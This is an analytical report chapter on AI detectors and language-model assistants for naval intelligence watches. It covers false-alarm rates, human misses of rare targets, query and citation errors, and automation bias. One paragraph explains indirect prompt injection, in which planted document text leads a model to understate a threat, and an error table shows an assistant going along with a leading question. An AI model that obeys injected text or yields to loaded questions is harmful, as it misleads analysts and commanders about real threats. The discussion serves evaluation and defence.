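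An officer therefore learns little from the claim that a detector is "90% accurate." It might mean that the detector catches 90% of hostile contacts, in which case four flags in five are still wrong at the looser threshold. It might mean that the detector is right about 90% of hostile contacts and 90% of the others, in which case it would raise 208 flags and only 4% would be right. Or it might mean that 90% of all its decisions are correct, which is worse than the 99.5% that software would score on these contacts if it never flagged anything. An officer needs the share of hostile contacts caught, the rate of false alarms, and an estimate of how many hostile contacts there are.

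### Who should choose the threshold

The looser threshold detects two more hostile vessels than the stricter one but raises about 36 more false alarms. If the analyst handles every flag correctly, the looser threshold is better when a miss is more than 18 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Missing a hostile contact near a convoy could leave a merchant ship on fire. A false alarm could, at worst, end with a warship firing on a fisherman. Some false alarms lead to a helicopter flight, but most take only a few minutes of an analyst's time. If each check took five minutes, 49 flags would take up about half of the eight-hour watch.

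The fleet commander, or an officer the commander delegates, should set the threshold for flagging a contact as hostile, because it determines how many missed attackers the command will risk to avoid wasted effort and provocation. Engineers can work out what each threshold would catch, and analysts can say how many flags they have time for, but neither group is accountable for what happens to the ship or the fisherman. The threshold can vary, and it makes sense to set it lower for contacts that could reach the convoy within half an hour than for boats moored 80 miles away.

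Navy documents leave the balance between misses and false alarms largely open. The targeting cell topic lists false positive and false negative rates among the measures by which the Navy will judge the software, but sets no value for any of them. According to DefenseScoop, users of SAILS, the track-scoring software that the Navy sought in 2025, were to be able to adjust the models' "objective functions", the formulas that define what a model is optimized for. These could include that balance. An analyst tired of alerts might then change the settings to get fewer of them, making the fleet likely to miss more attackers, and the commander might not find out.

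### How well detectors perform

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 provide measured results, though for easier problems than the one in the strait. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 858 real cargo voyages in the Baltic and 858 artificial anomalies, made by distorting routes or roughly doubling a ship's speed near undersea cables. On voyages held back for testing, the classifier had 122 hits, 49 misses, 38 false alarms and 134 correct rejections. About 76% of its flags were right, but half of the test voyages were anomalies.

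Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, added detours to real ship tracks from the Bass Strait, between mainland Australia and Tasmania. Ships also make detours to avoid storms, so the researchers gave their model wind and wave data. It caught 83% of the planted detours with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, compared with 12% for a similar model without weather data, but the results varied between runs by more than that difference. Each planted detour also shifted the ship two degrees east, about 90 nautical miles at that latitude, and few attackers would be so obvious.

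The table shows the published rates applied to the invented watch, in which 10 of the 2,000 contacts are hostile. The calculation assumes that each detector would find hostile vessels as easily as it found planted anomalies, which is generous to the detectors.

| Detector | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Flags on the watch | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, looser threshold | 90% | 2% | 49 | 18% |
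| Invented, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.2% | 11 | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues | 83% | 9.7% | About 201 | 4% |
| Oliva and colleagues | 71% | 22% | About 447 | 1.6% |

Even the looser invented detector is thus a good deal better than these two.

Many papers instead report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal case. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but misleading for planning a watch. Hwang and colleagues tested 16 models on cargo ship and tanker tracks from western Australia. For sudden changes of course and speed, the best AUC was about 94% when the researchers altered one track segment in 20, but the average precision, roughly the share of flags that are right across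 all thresholds, was 29%. When they altered one segment in 100, average precision fell to about 5%.

The kind of anomaly affected detection even more than the choice of model. No model's AUC exceeded 55% when a ship's reported position jumped but its reported speed and course stayed the same. The best AUC for near-collisions was 75%, and detection generally improved when the researchers gave a model both ships' tracks instead of one. A detector that examines each track separately can easily miss a boat that is dangerous only because of its position relative to the convoy.

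The flag rate also depends on whether one counts records or ships. On one day of Danish AIS data, a detector described in *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) marked 3.5% of records as anomalous. Those records came from 72 of the 94 vessels, so an alert for each affected ship would have flagged about three-quarters of the traffic.

Finding vessels that don't broadcast on AIS is a separate problem. Grimm and colleagues tested whether software could match satellite detections of ships' radio signals to AIS tracks. A detection with no match may come from a dark vessel. They used real tracks of US cargo ships and simulated radio detections with an average error of about a kilometer. Their statistical model reached an AUC of 64% at first and 85% at best, while a simple rule based on the nearest track in space and time reached 90%. A navy buying an elaborate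 detector should check how much it improves on such a rule.

*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes a test run aboard a satellite on real images. Off Dakar, the software matched 8 of 10 AIS-verified vessels between two images and found one dark vessel in both. Ten vessels are too few to tell whether the system works half the time or almost always. The software also ignored anything shorter than 60 meters, which would exclude most small attack boats.

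I would expect all of this to transfer poorly to combat.

The researchers planted nearly all the anomalies themselves, and *AIS-LLM* (2025) did the same, so the scores measure how well the software finds anomalies its testers thought of. Oliva and colleagues call their results a controlled stress test and say that independent real anomalies are still needed. An enemy who knows what the software looks for will try to move like ordinary traffic, such as a ferry. War also changes normal traffic, because merchant ships divert and fishing fleets stay in port, and a detector trained on peacetime routes may then flag many harmless ships. The track-based detectors also learned from AIS data, which the contact ahead of the convoy isn't transmitting.

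### Why people miss rare targets

An analyst who checks flags also applies a detection threshold, and that threshold shifts with how common targets are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

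Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, so that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed at the hospital. Knowing that the second reading was a study could also have affected the results, but one would expect the radiologists to take more care with what they believed were real patients.

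*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional experience made no significant difference. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average across studies.

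Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting thoughts in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people. If they are right, shorter watches might help more than instructions to be suspicious. Most of these experiments use separate still images, but continuous search is closer to watching a live map. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people also miss the rarer of two targets more often in that setting.

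### What false alarms do to later responses

At the looser threshold, an analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right 82% of the time. There is about a one-in-ten chance that the first ten flags of the watch are all false. After such a run, the analyst may well respond to the eleventh more slowly or demand more evidence before believing it. This is false-alarm fatigue, often called the cry-wolf effect.

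Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward answering "no target" was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. An analyst who dismisses a flag and then hears a fisherman answer the radio gets that kind of feedback, perhaps dozens of times a night, and may shift the same way. But this is an inference from visual search experiments, not a measurement of naval watches.

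Even modest fatigue would change the choice of threshold. The looser setting flags nine hostile contacts and the stricter one flags seven. If false alarms lead the analyst to dismiss more than two of the nine, the looser setting catches fewer than the stricter one, provided the analyst accepts all seven correct flags at the stricter setting. A commander who wants to catch more attackers by lowering the threshold may therefore need to add analysts.

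### The contact without a flag

Someone reviewing a false alarm can reject it, but nothing prompts anyone to check a hostile contact that the software failed to flag. The display may show that contact with the same symbol as a ferry.

The detector also makes the hostile contacts it misses harder to find. Before it runs, 1 contact in 200 is hostile. After it has flagged nine of the ten hostile contacts at the looser threshold, the last one is among about 1,951 unflagged contacts, a rate of 0.05%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Phone players aren't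 intelligence officers, but the result is worrying because a better detector leaves rarer misses, which people are probably less likely to catch.

Random checks of unflagged contacts don't help much, because an analyst who found time to examine 50 would have less than a 3% chance of including the hostile one. It is more sensible to check the contacts that could do the most harm, such as every vessel able to reach the convoy within 20 minutes, whatever its score. This still misses the attack boat if the tracker has merged it with a ferry or if no sensor has detected it.

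The order of work may also matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared ways of showing a computer's marks on mammograms. Participants missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. An analyst can't search 2,000 contacts this way, but could look over the water around the convoy before turning on the flags.

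Other remedies have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by mixing in known test targets and telling people afterward how they had done. The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target they had inserted, so practice on simulated attack boats might do little to help an analyst notice a hostile trawler. Simulated contacts would also need to stay on one analyst's screen, because another headquarters that saw them on a shared picture might send a ship to investigate.

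## How the assistant answers questions

When an analyst asks about a contact ahead of a convoy, the assistant may query the database of tracks, summarize documents, or generate text from what its language model learned in training. The answer looks the same whichever method the assistant used, even though each method can go wrong in its own way.

### Queries, documents and training

In query translation, a language model turns a question in ordinary English into a formal query, usually in a language called SQL, that a database of tracks can run. The model works from the question and a description of the database's tables and columns. The database runs the query and returns the matching records, and the model puts them into words. Because the database does the counting and measuring, the arithmetic is reliable as long as the query is right. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the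 field, describes a progression from hand-written templates to language models that can write queries for many different databases.

*VTS-LLM* (2025) describes such an assistant for vessel traffic services, the shore stations that monitor ships in busy waters. Professional operators helped shape the test questions, which include a request for a list of "VLCCs and DDVs in the Strait" (very large crude carriers and deep-draft vessels). A ship database may have no column for either term, so the researchers also gave the assistant a collection of maritime texts.

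Patrol reports and diplomatic cables need a different method, called retrieval-augmented generation, because their content doesn't fit into columns. Software divides the documents into passages, searches for those most relevant to the question, and adds the top few to the model's input. The model writes its answer from these passages, so it can't use an important one that ranked too low. A search by meaning can find "fast patrol craft" when the analyst types "attack boat", while a search by exact words is better for a hull number. NAVWAR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Electronic Performance Support System (EPSS)* (2026), a request from the command that buys the Navy's information systems, calls for running both searches in parallel, then ranking the results and removing duplicates.

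A language model can also answer without any records, using the general information about ships, weapons and coastlines it learned from a huge amount of text. It can explain what a transponder does or what a type of boat usually carries, but its training data contains nothing about what is happening in this strait tonight. It can also hallucinate, which means producing a plausible detail that no source supports. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, Rear Admiral BryerJoyner considers reducing hallucinations a top priority as the Navy brings AI into its maritime operations centers.

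Some designs fall between these methods. In *Using LLMs for Analyzing AIS Data*, Merten, Dejaegere and Sakr (2025) compared a database interface with three alternatives in which the model reasons directly over the ship data, given as raw records, compressed tracks, or tracks converted into meaningful events. If an assistant works that way, the model, rather than the database, may have calculated a distance in its answer, and the analyst would have to know the design to tell which one did.

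An assistant can use several methods in one reply. Suppose this is its answer about the contact:

> A small vessel is 12 nautical miles ahead of the convoy and approaching at 24 knots. A patrol reported two attack boats leaving a nearby inlet yesterday evening. These boats carry short-range rockets and usually attack in pairs, so a second vessel is probably close by.

The opening sentence comes from the track database, and the sentence about the patrol comes from a retrieved report. The details about rockets and attacking in pairs come from the model's training, and may describe another navy's boats or tactics that are ten years out of date. The most serious error is the phrase "these boats", which treats an unknown vessel as one of the two attack boats, although no record connects the contact to the inlet. The reply then adds a second vessel that no sensor has detected.

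### Which hostile vessels are within 50 nautical miles?

The analyst next types: "Which hostile vessels are within 50 nautical miles of the convoy?" It sounds precise, and a model could reasonably translate it into this simplified query:

```
SELECT track_number, last_position
FROM tracks
WHERE identity_label = 'HOSTILE'
  AND type = 'SURFACE'
  AND distance(last_position, convoy_position) <= 50
```

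The query runs without an error but leaves out the contact 12 miles ahead, because that contact is labeled "unknown", and it leaves out every suspect track. The commander needs to know which contacts could attack the convoy, so the query is much too narrow, though leaving out those tracks might suit an analyst who wants a list of confirmed enemies. The query also excludes submarines, because one line limits the search to surface tracks.

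The query doesn't account for who assigned the label, when, or how. An officer at this headquarters may have assigned it an hour ago after looking at an image, an allied ship may have assigned it yesterday, or a program may have assigned it automatically. If two headquarters disagree about a track, the answer depends on which one's label the database stores in that column. The query could also return the author and time of each label, but only if the database keeps them.

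Then there is the age of the positions. Suppose a two-hour-old report puts a hostile ship 80 miles from where the convoy is now. The query excludes it. At 20 knots, though, the ship could have covered 40 miles since the report:

nearest possible distance = plotted distance − (speed × age of report) = 80 − (20 × 2) = 40 nautical miles

The vessel could also have moved in the other direction and now be 120 miles away. A safer query would include any vessel whose nearest possible distance is 50 miles or less, and would mark which ones are certainly inside the circle and which only might be. With two-hour-old reports and ships that can make 20 knots, the query has to search out to 90 miles, which covers more than three times the area of the 50-mile circle. If the vessel is unidentified, someone also has to choose a speed for it. At 24 knots, its nearest possible distance falls to 32 miles.

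Access rules also affect the answer. Many databases apply row-level security, which hides individual records from users who lack permission to see them. The query then runs on the remaining records, so "two hostile vessels" means two that this analyst is allowed to see. A note about withheld records would help, but even the existence of a contact can be secret if it reveals what a sensor can detect. A fleet has to decide in advance whether the assistant may say that its answer is incomplete.

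Combining records can also cause the opposite problem, an answer more sensitive than any of its sources. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could work out which units are most vulnerable over the next 60 days, even if no single document contained that assessment. Lee sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this warning, but the same thing could happen with a fleet's fuel and repair records.

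These invented counts show how much the reading of the question matters:

| Reading of the question | Vessels in the answer |
|---|---|
| Hostile label, last known position within 50 miles | 2 |
| Hostile or suspect label, last known position within 50 miles | 7 |
| Hostile or suspect label, could be within 50 miles by now | 11 |
| Hostile, suspect or unknown label, could be within 50 miles by now | 46 |

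Two vessels are probably too few for an officer protecting a convoy, and 46 are a lot to read about at 02:10. A useful reply would state how the assistant interpreted the question, so that the analyst can see what to ask next. For example: "Two vessels with a hostile label were last reported within 50 nautical miles. Five suspect vessels were also in that area, and the nearest unknown vessel is 12 miles away."

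Companies have had the same difficulty with their own data. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) cites LinkedIn's experience with query translation, where the problems included ambiguous questions, changing database structures, and users who needed an explanation along with the result. *EntSQL* (2026) tests questions whose answers depend on an organization's private rules and reporting conventions. A fleet has such conventions too, and if its staff always count suspect vessels in a convoy briefing, somebody has to give the assistant that rule because the track database won't contain it.

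### Language-model tools in Maven

Maven Smart System, which already supplies the picture to many US headquarters, also has tools built on language models. CSIS lists these tools, citing unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads works with documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build language-model functions without writing code. Another tool is a policy library for officials who decide what the United States may share with foreign partners. Threads seems closest to document retrieval, while an Agent Studio assistant could combine all three methods, depending on what its builder connects to it.

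Palantir's documents show that Maven includes these tools, but not how many people use them or how well they work. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven as a whole, according to the Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Some of them may never open an assistant.

The clearest case of a fielded tool comes from U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that specialists sat beside the command's watch staff during the 2026 war with Iran and built tools for them in Maven. One tool summarized the State Department cables most likely to affect the command, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another takes about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the past 24 hours, including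 how many movements were late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said four or five people used to spend hours on that summary.

About half of the roughly 33 tools remain in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which attributes all the figures to Samuelson. Late movements are a good subject for a test because the command could check each total against a manual count. The published accounts give the speed of the summaries but no error rate.

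Officials may also have used Maven to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A source to whom Palantir demonstrated Maven told the BBC that they often did, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. If so, omissions matter a great deal, because a superior who sees only one page can't notice what the software left out.

Palantir has demonstrated more ambitious uses. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives proposed courses of action, and uses the same interface to carry parts of the plan forward. CSIS describes the scenario as illustrating what were then future capabilities. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir showed detections from an outside AI system entering Maven, where an assistant could answer questions about them. These demonstrations make it plausible that the connections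 work, but Palantir chose the data and the questions.

CSIS described Maven as running on Claude, a model from Anthropic, but that changed this year. After a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In March, an officer told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He mentioned Maven users' experience with newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and with xAI's Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

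The BBC's sources, however, said in early October that the department had still been using Claude the previous week, and several said it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon stated on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Six days later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, adds that the people who build an application choose its model.

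ChatGPT and Grok therefore probably answer questions in Maven today. Sankar was describing the whole department, so his remarks don't establish that Google's models or Nemotron do too. He and Michael both had reasons to present the change as painless, and Michael cited no test to support his claim that users preferred the new models. Analysts may no longer be able to rely on an error rate measured with Claude. Two assistants in Maven may also run on different models and answer the same question differently.

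### Plain-language track data for MTC2

In February 2025 the Navy asked small companies for software to store track data in plain language. The software was for Maritime Tactical Command and Control (MTC2), the Navy's next-generation command system, which displays the shared picture. Navy SBIR's *Enhanced Language-oriented Data for Track Management and Data Analytics* (2025) calls the existing technology "extremely dated" and says it provides only tracks on a map with some overlays.

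The Navy wanted a "restricted natural language", which generally means a limited set of words and sentence patterns that both people and computers can interpret. A made-up entry might read, "Track 4127 has label hostile, assigned by the fleet watch at 20:00, source satellite image." Operators would browse such facts directly and could add notes on a fact's status, provenance and validity. The software would also link back to external sources. If it worked, an analyst who asked about hostile vessels could see who had assigned each label without opening another system.

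The request also requires that stored facts never be changed, so nobody could rewrite the 20:00 entry. That helps with audits, but a correction would have to be a new entry. Software that retrieved only the old entry would repeat a label that the watch had already withdrawn. This error could have serious consequences, because the uses the Navy listed include near-real-time judgments about which weapons suit a target.

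The Navy's request does not show that anyone delivered the software, and it does not mention a large language model. An assistant could use such data, but the Navy did not ask for one.

### Six kinds of error

Reporting only that the assistant was wrong is too vague to help anyone fix the error. The errors below have different causes, and one reply can contain several of them.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the strait |
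|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The query does not match the question | The analyst means suspect vessels too, but the query selects only hostile ones |
| Outdated record | The record was right once but isn't now | The answer places a ship 80 miles away on the basis of a two-hour-old report |
| Unsupported inference | The answer goes beyond what the records establish | The reply treats the unknown contact as one of the two attack boats |
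| Omission | Relevant material never reaches the answer | A later report corrects the patrol's sighting but ranks too low in the search |
| Citation that does not support its sentence | The cited record exists but does not contain the claim | The reply cites the patrol report for the boats' rockets, which the patrol never mentioned |
| Agreement with a leading question | The answer adopts an assumption in the question | Asked why the contact is about to attack, the assistant lists reasons instead of noting that no one has identified it |

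Different errors need different fixes. A better model might write fewer wrong queries, but it can't update a two-hour-old position. More frequent sensor reports would fix the position, but not a bad citation. Some errors also cause others. If a query leaves out suspect tracks, the answer omits them too, and the fix is to correct the query.

Researchers usually measure query translation by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same records as a correct query written for the test. The order of the records doesn't matter, as EntSQL specifies. This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because many different queries can return the same records. But it slightly overstates accuracy, because a wrong query can also return the right records. For example, a query that wrongly leaves out suspect vessels is marked correct if there were none that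 night.

*ESQ-Bench* (2026) tests how well models translate questions into queries for Oracle databases, which are common in large organizations. In a pilot in June 2026, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote queries for 46 questions. Of these queries, 45 ran, but only 28 of those (62%) returned the right result. The other 17 returned wrong results without an error message. Only two of the 46 queries exactly matched the wording of the test's own query, so scoring by exact wording would have greatly understated the model's accuracy.

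GPT-4o, a larger model, then attempted a bank of 550 questions in three tiers and scored 79.8%, 60.3% and 57.2%. It had scored 95.8% on the third tier of an earlier, much smaller set. A supplier who quotes one accuracy figure should therefore also say how many questions it is based on and what they were like. Both models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

Wording can matter more than the difficulty of the task. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) tests how well models translate requests into JQL, the search language of the work-tracking program Jira. Models given one attempt got over 90% right when the request closely followed the database's own terms, but less than 30% when it paraphrased them. An analyst under pressure is more likely to type "anything nasty near the merchants?" than a sentence that mirrors the database. VTS-LLM's test set accounts for this by wording each question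 in three ways, in an operator's usual style, as a short command and as a formal sentence.

Realistic databases have also been much harder than simple ones. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* reports that early leading models answered about 91% of the questions in Spider, an older academic test, but only 17–21% in Spider 2.0, which uses the large databases and multi-step tasks of real companies. Newer models have since replaced these, so the low scores are poor evidence of what Maven can do now, but the size of the drop is still a reason to test an assistant on a fleet's real database.

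Even a high score on the standard tests would leave some of the convoy question untested. *GROUND* (2026) points out that these tests don't focus on approved definitions (in the strait, what counts as hostile), required filters (how old a position may be) or row-level security (which records the analyst may see). The tests' answer keys can also be faulty. *TSSDA* (2026), which is about building a test for data recorded over time, cites a paper called *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

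Comparable figures for the other errors in military assistants do not seem to be public. This gap is serious for citations, because the Navy relies on them as a safeguard. NAVWAR requires "verifiable citations for every response" but doesn't say what share of them must be correct.

Citation accuracy is fairly simple to measure in principle. An evaluator takes a sample of answers, splits them into factual statements, and checks whether each cited record supports its statement. Suppose a sample contains 100 statements, of which 80 have a citation, and 60 of those citations support their statements. Then 75% of the citations are accurate, but only 60% of all the statements are supported by a cited record. A supplier could quote either figure, and an assistant that cited only its safest statements would do very well on the first measure.

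An evaluator can measure agreement with leading questions by asking the same question in neutral and loaded forms, such as "What could this contact be?" and "This is an attack boat, isn't it?" The records are identical, so any change in the assistant's assessment comes from the wording. Omissions take the most work to measure because someone has to search all the records to establish what the answer should have contained.

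The errors also accumulate. Suppose the query is right 80% of the time, the records are current 90% of the time, and the model reports them faithfully 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps go right in about 68% of answers (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95). A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy if it had tested only the last step.

### What grounding can and cannot prevent

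Grounding means tying each statement in an assistant's answer to a record that supports it. If the fleet had required grounding in the reply about the contact, the sentence about rockets would have needed a source. If the search found none, the software should have removed the sentence or marked it as general knowledge. Grounding would also have shown that the phrase "these boats" was unsupported, because no record connects the contact to the inlet. It is a good defense against invented ships and reports, and against old training data that looks like current intelligence.

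The assistant can summarize and cite a report accurately even when the report itself is wrong. Suppose a patrol mistook two fishing boats for attack boats in poor light. A short summary of its report can easily turn "a patrol reported two attack boats", which is true, into "two attack boats left the inlet", which is false.

Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, made a similar point in October 2026. He predicted in MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) that engineers will eventually eliminate hallucinations, but "you're always going to have that [challenge] in bad data". He is probably right about the data. His prediction about hallucinations is harder to assess because he gave no evidence for it in the published remarks. He thought trained people were the best way to detect bad data, which assumes that they have the time and evidence to do so.

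Citations can also hide double counting. If an answer cites the patrol report and two briefs that copied it, grounding links the statement to three documents, even though only one crew saw the boats. Analysts can trace the statement back to that crew only if the provenance is complete.

Grounding answers in retrieved documents also doesn't protect against hostile text in those documents. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. If an adversary gets a document into the collection, the model may follow text in it as instructions and, for example, understate a threat. This is called indirect prompt injection. The answer can still cite the document correctly, because the document is a genuine record. NAVWAR requires defenses against such attacks and says that no one must be able to manipulate the AI into running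 unauthorized commands or accessing unauthorized data. Those limits reduce the damage an attack can do, but even an assistant that can only read and write text could still give the analyst a misleading answer.

Grounding an assistant's answers in documents works best when the organization controls those documents. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated collection of approved procedures, and NAVWAR's assistant would use mainly technical documents to help the people who run and maintain tactical networks. When a company asked how that assistant should handle conflicting, obsolete or incomplete sources, the Navy replied that it would supply only authoritative ones. That is reasonable for repair manuals, but an intelligence watch can't do the same because its reports conflict, arrive late and sometimes come from people who want to deceive it.

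One question on the same list was what the software should display when it has no sufficiently grounded answer. The Navy replied that it would not provide advice at that stage. For the contact ahead of the convoy, the right answer may well be that no record identifies it.

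## Trust, reliance and automation bias

A wrong flag or answer causes harm only when somebody acts on it. In the strait, the assistant has treated an unknown vessel as one of two attack boats, and the analyst has a few minutes to accept that, reject it or look for better evidence. Researchers have tested students, cadets, doctors and navigators in roughly this position. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with intelligence officers on a watch floor, so this section has to rely on these results.

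### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do set tasks. Reliance is behavior, such as reporting an output without checking it. The two often go together, but not always. An analyst who distrusts the assistant may still repeat its answer at 02:10 because there is no time to do anything else. Another may trust it but check every answer because the commander insists.

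Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, though some have tried measuring brain activity and facial expressions. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of Chinese respondents, but only 25% of Americans, said they trusted AI. They worry that such national differences could hamper coordination within NATO. That is possible, but opinions about AI in general are weak evidence of how an officer will respond to a particular alert.

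Calibrated reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People sometimes reject correct output and sometimes accept incorrect output. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with software despite available evidence against it, leads to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the analyst reports an attack boat because the software identified one, although the image on the next screen shows fishing nets. In an error of omission, the analyst overlooks a boat turning toward the convoy in plain view because the software did not flag it.

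The words "despite available evidence" matter. If every record supports a wrong identification, an analyst who accepts it is unlucky, not biased.

Complacency, a related problem, occurs when a person monitors a system less closely than its reliability warrants because it usually works. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). An analyst with three urgent tasks, for example, gives the least attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

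Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which a person ignores or rejects correct output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. A loose flag threshold can produce this false-alarm fatigue. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people prefer their own judgment to an algorithm's despite having evidence that the algorithm is better.

### Two rates instead of one score

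A simple way to measure reliance is to count two things separately:

acceptance of correct outputs = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs

rejection of wrong outputs = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

Suppose four analysts review the same 100 identifications, 80 right and 20 wrong. For simplicity, assume each has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right one.

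| Analyst | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Outputs accepted in total | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 | 92 |
| B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 | 68 |
| C | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100 | 80 |
| D | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 40 | 60 |

Analysts A and B each accept 80 outputs, and both might rate their trust in the software at four out of five, but A makes 8 errors and B makes 32. B accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so B would do as well by choosing 80 at random. This difference between the analysts doesn't show up in a trust score or in the total number of outputs accepted.

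Analyst D never accepts a wrong identification but is right less often than C, who accepts every one. D's caution makes sense only if accepting a wrong identification is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

These rates cover only what the software produced. To measure errors of omission, an evaluator also has to count how many of the hostile contacts the software missed are found by the analyst unaided. That takes far more than one watch, since the looser detector in the strait leaves only one hostile contact unflagged. Wrong answers from a good assistant are also rare. If 2% of its answers are wrong, an evaluator needs 500 answers to see how the analyst handles ten errors.

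Agreement can also look like reliance. If an analyst has already concluded that a contact is a fishing boat, accepting a flag that agrees does not show reliance on the system. Many experiments therefore have participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterward.

### Simulated flight and combat identification

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*) asked students to keep an aircraft on track in a simplified flight simulator while monitoring gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but only the gauges were completely reliable.

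When the aid failed to announce an event, students who used it responded correctly about 59% of the time, while students without an aid caught about 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed it in about 65% of cases. Both kinds of error occurred even though the correct information was in view.

The 97% also shows how easy the monitoring was. A student could watch every gauge, but an analyst can't watch 2,000 contacts, and no display in the strait is always right. An analyst without software would miss far more than 3% of events. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people stop looking when they have an automated aid, but it gives little reason to think they would do better without one.

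*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) uses a task closer to identifying contacts. A soldier's identification aid queries a target, and a friendly target with a working transponder answers. If nothing answers, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. An analyst faces much the same uncertainty about a vessel with no AIS signal.

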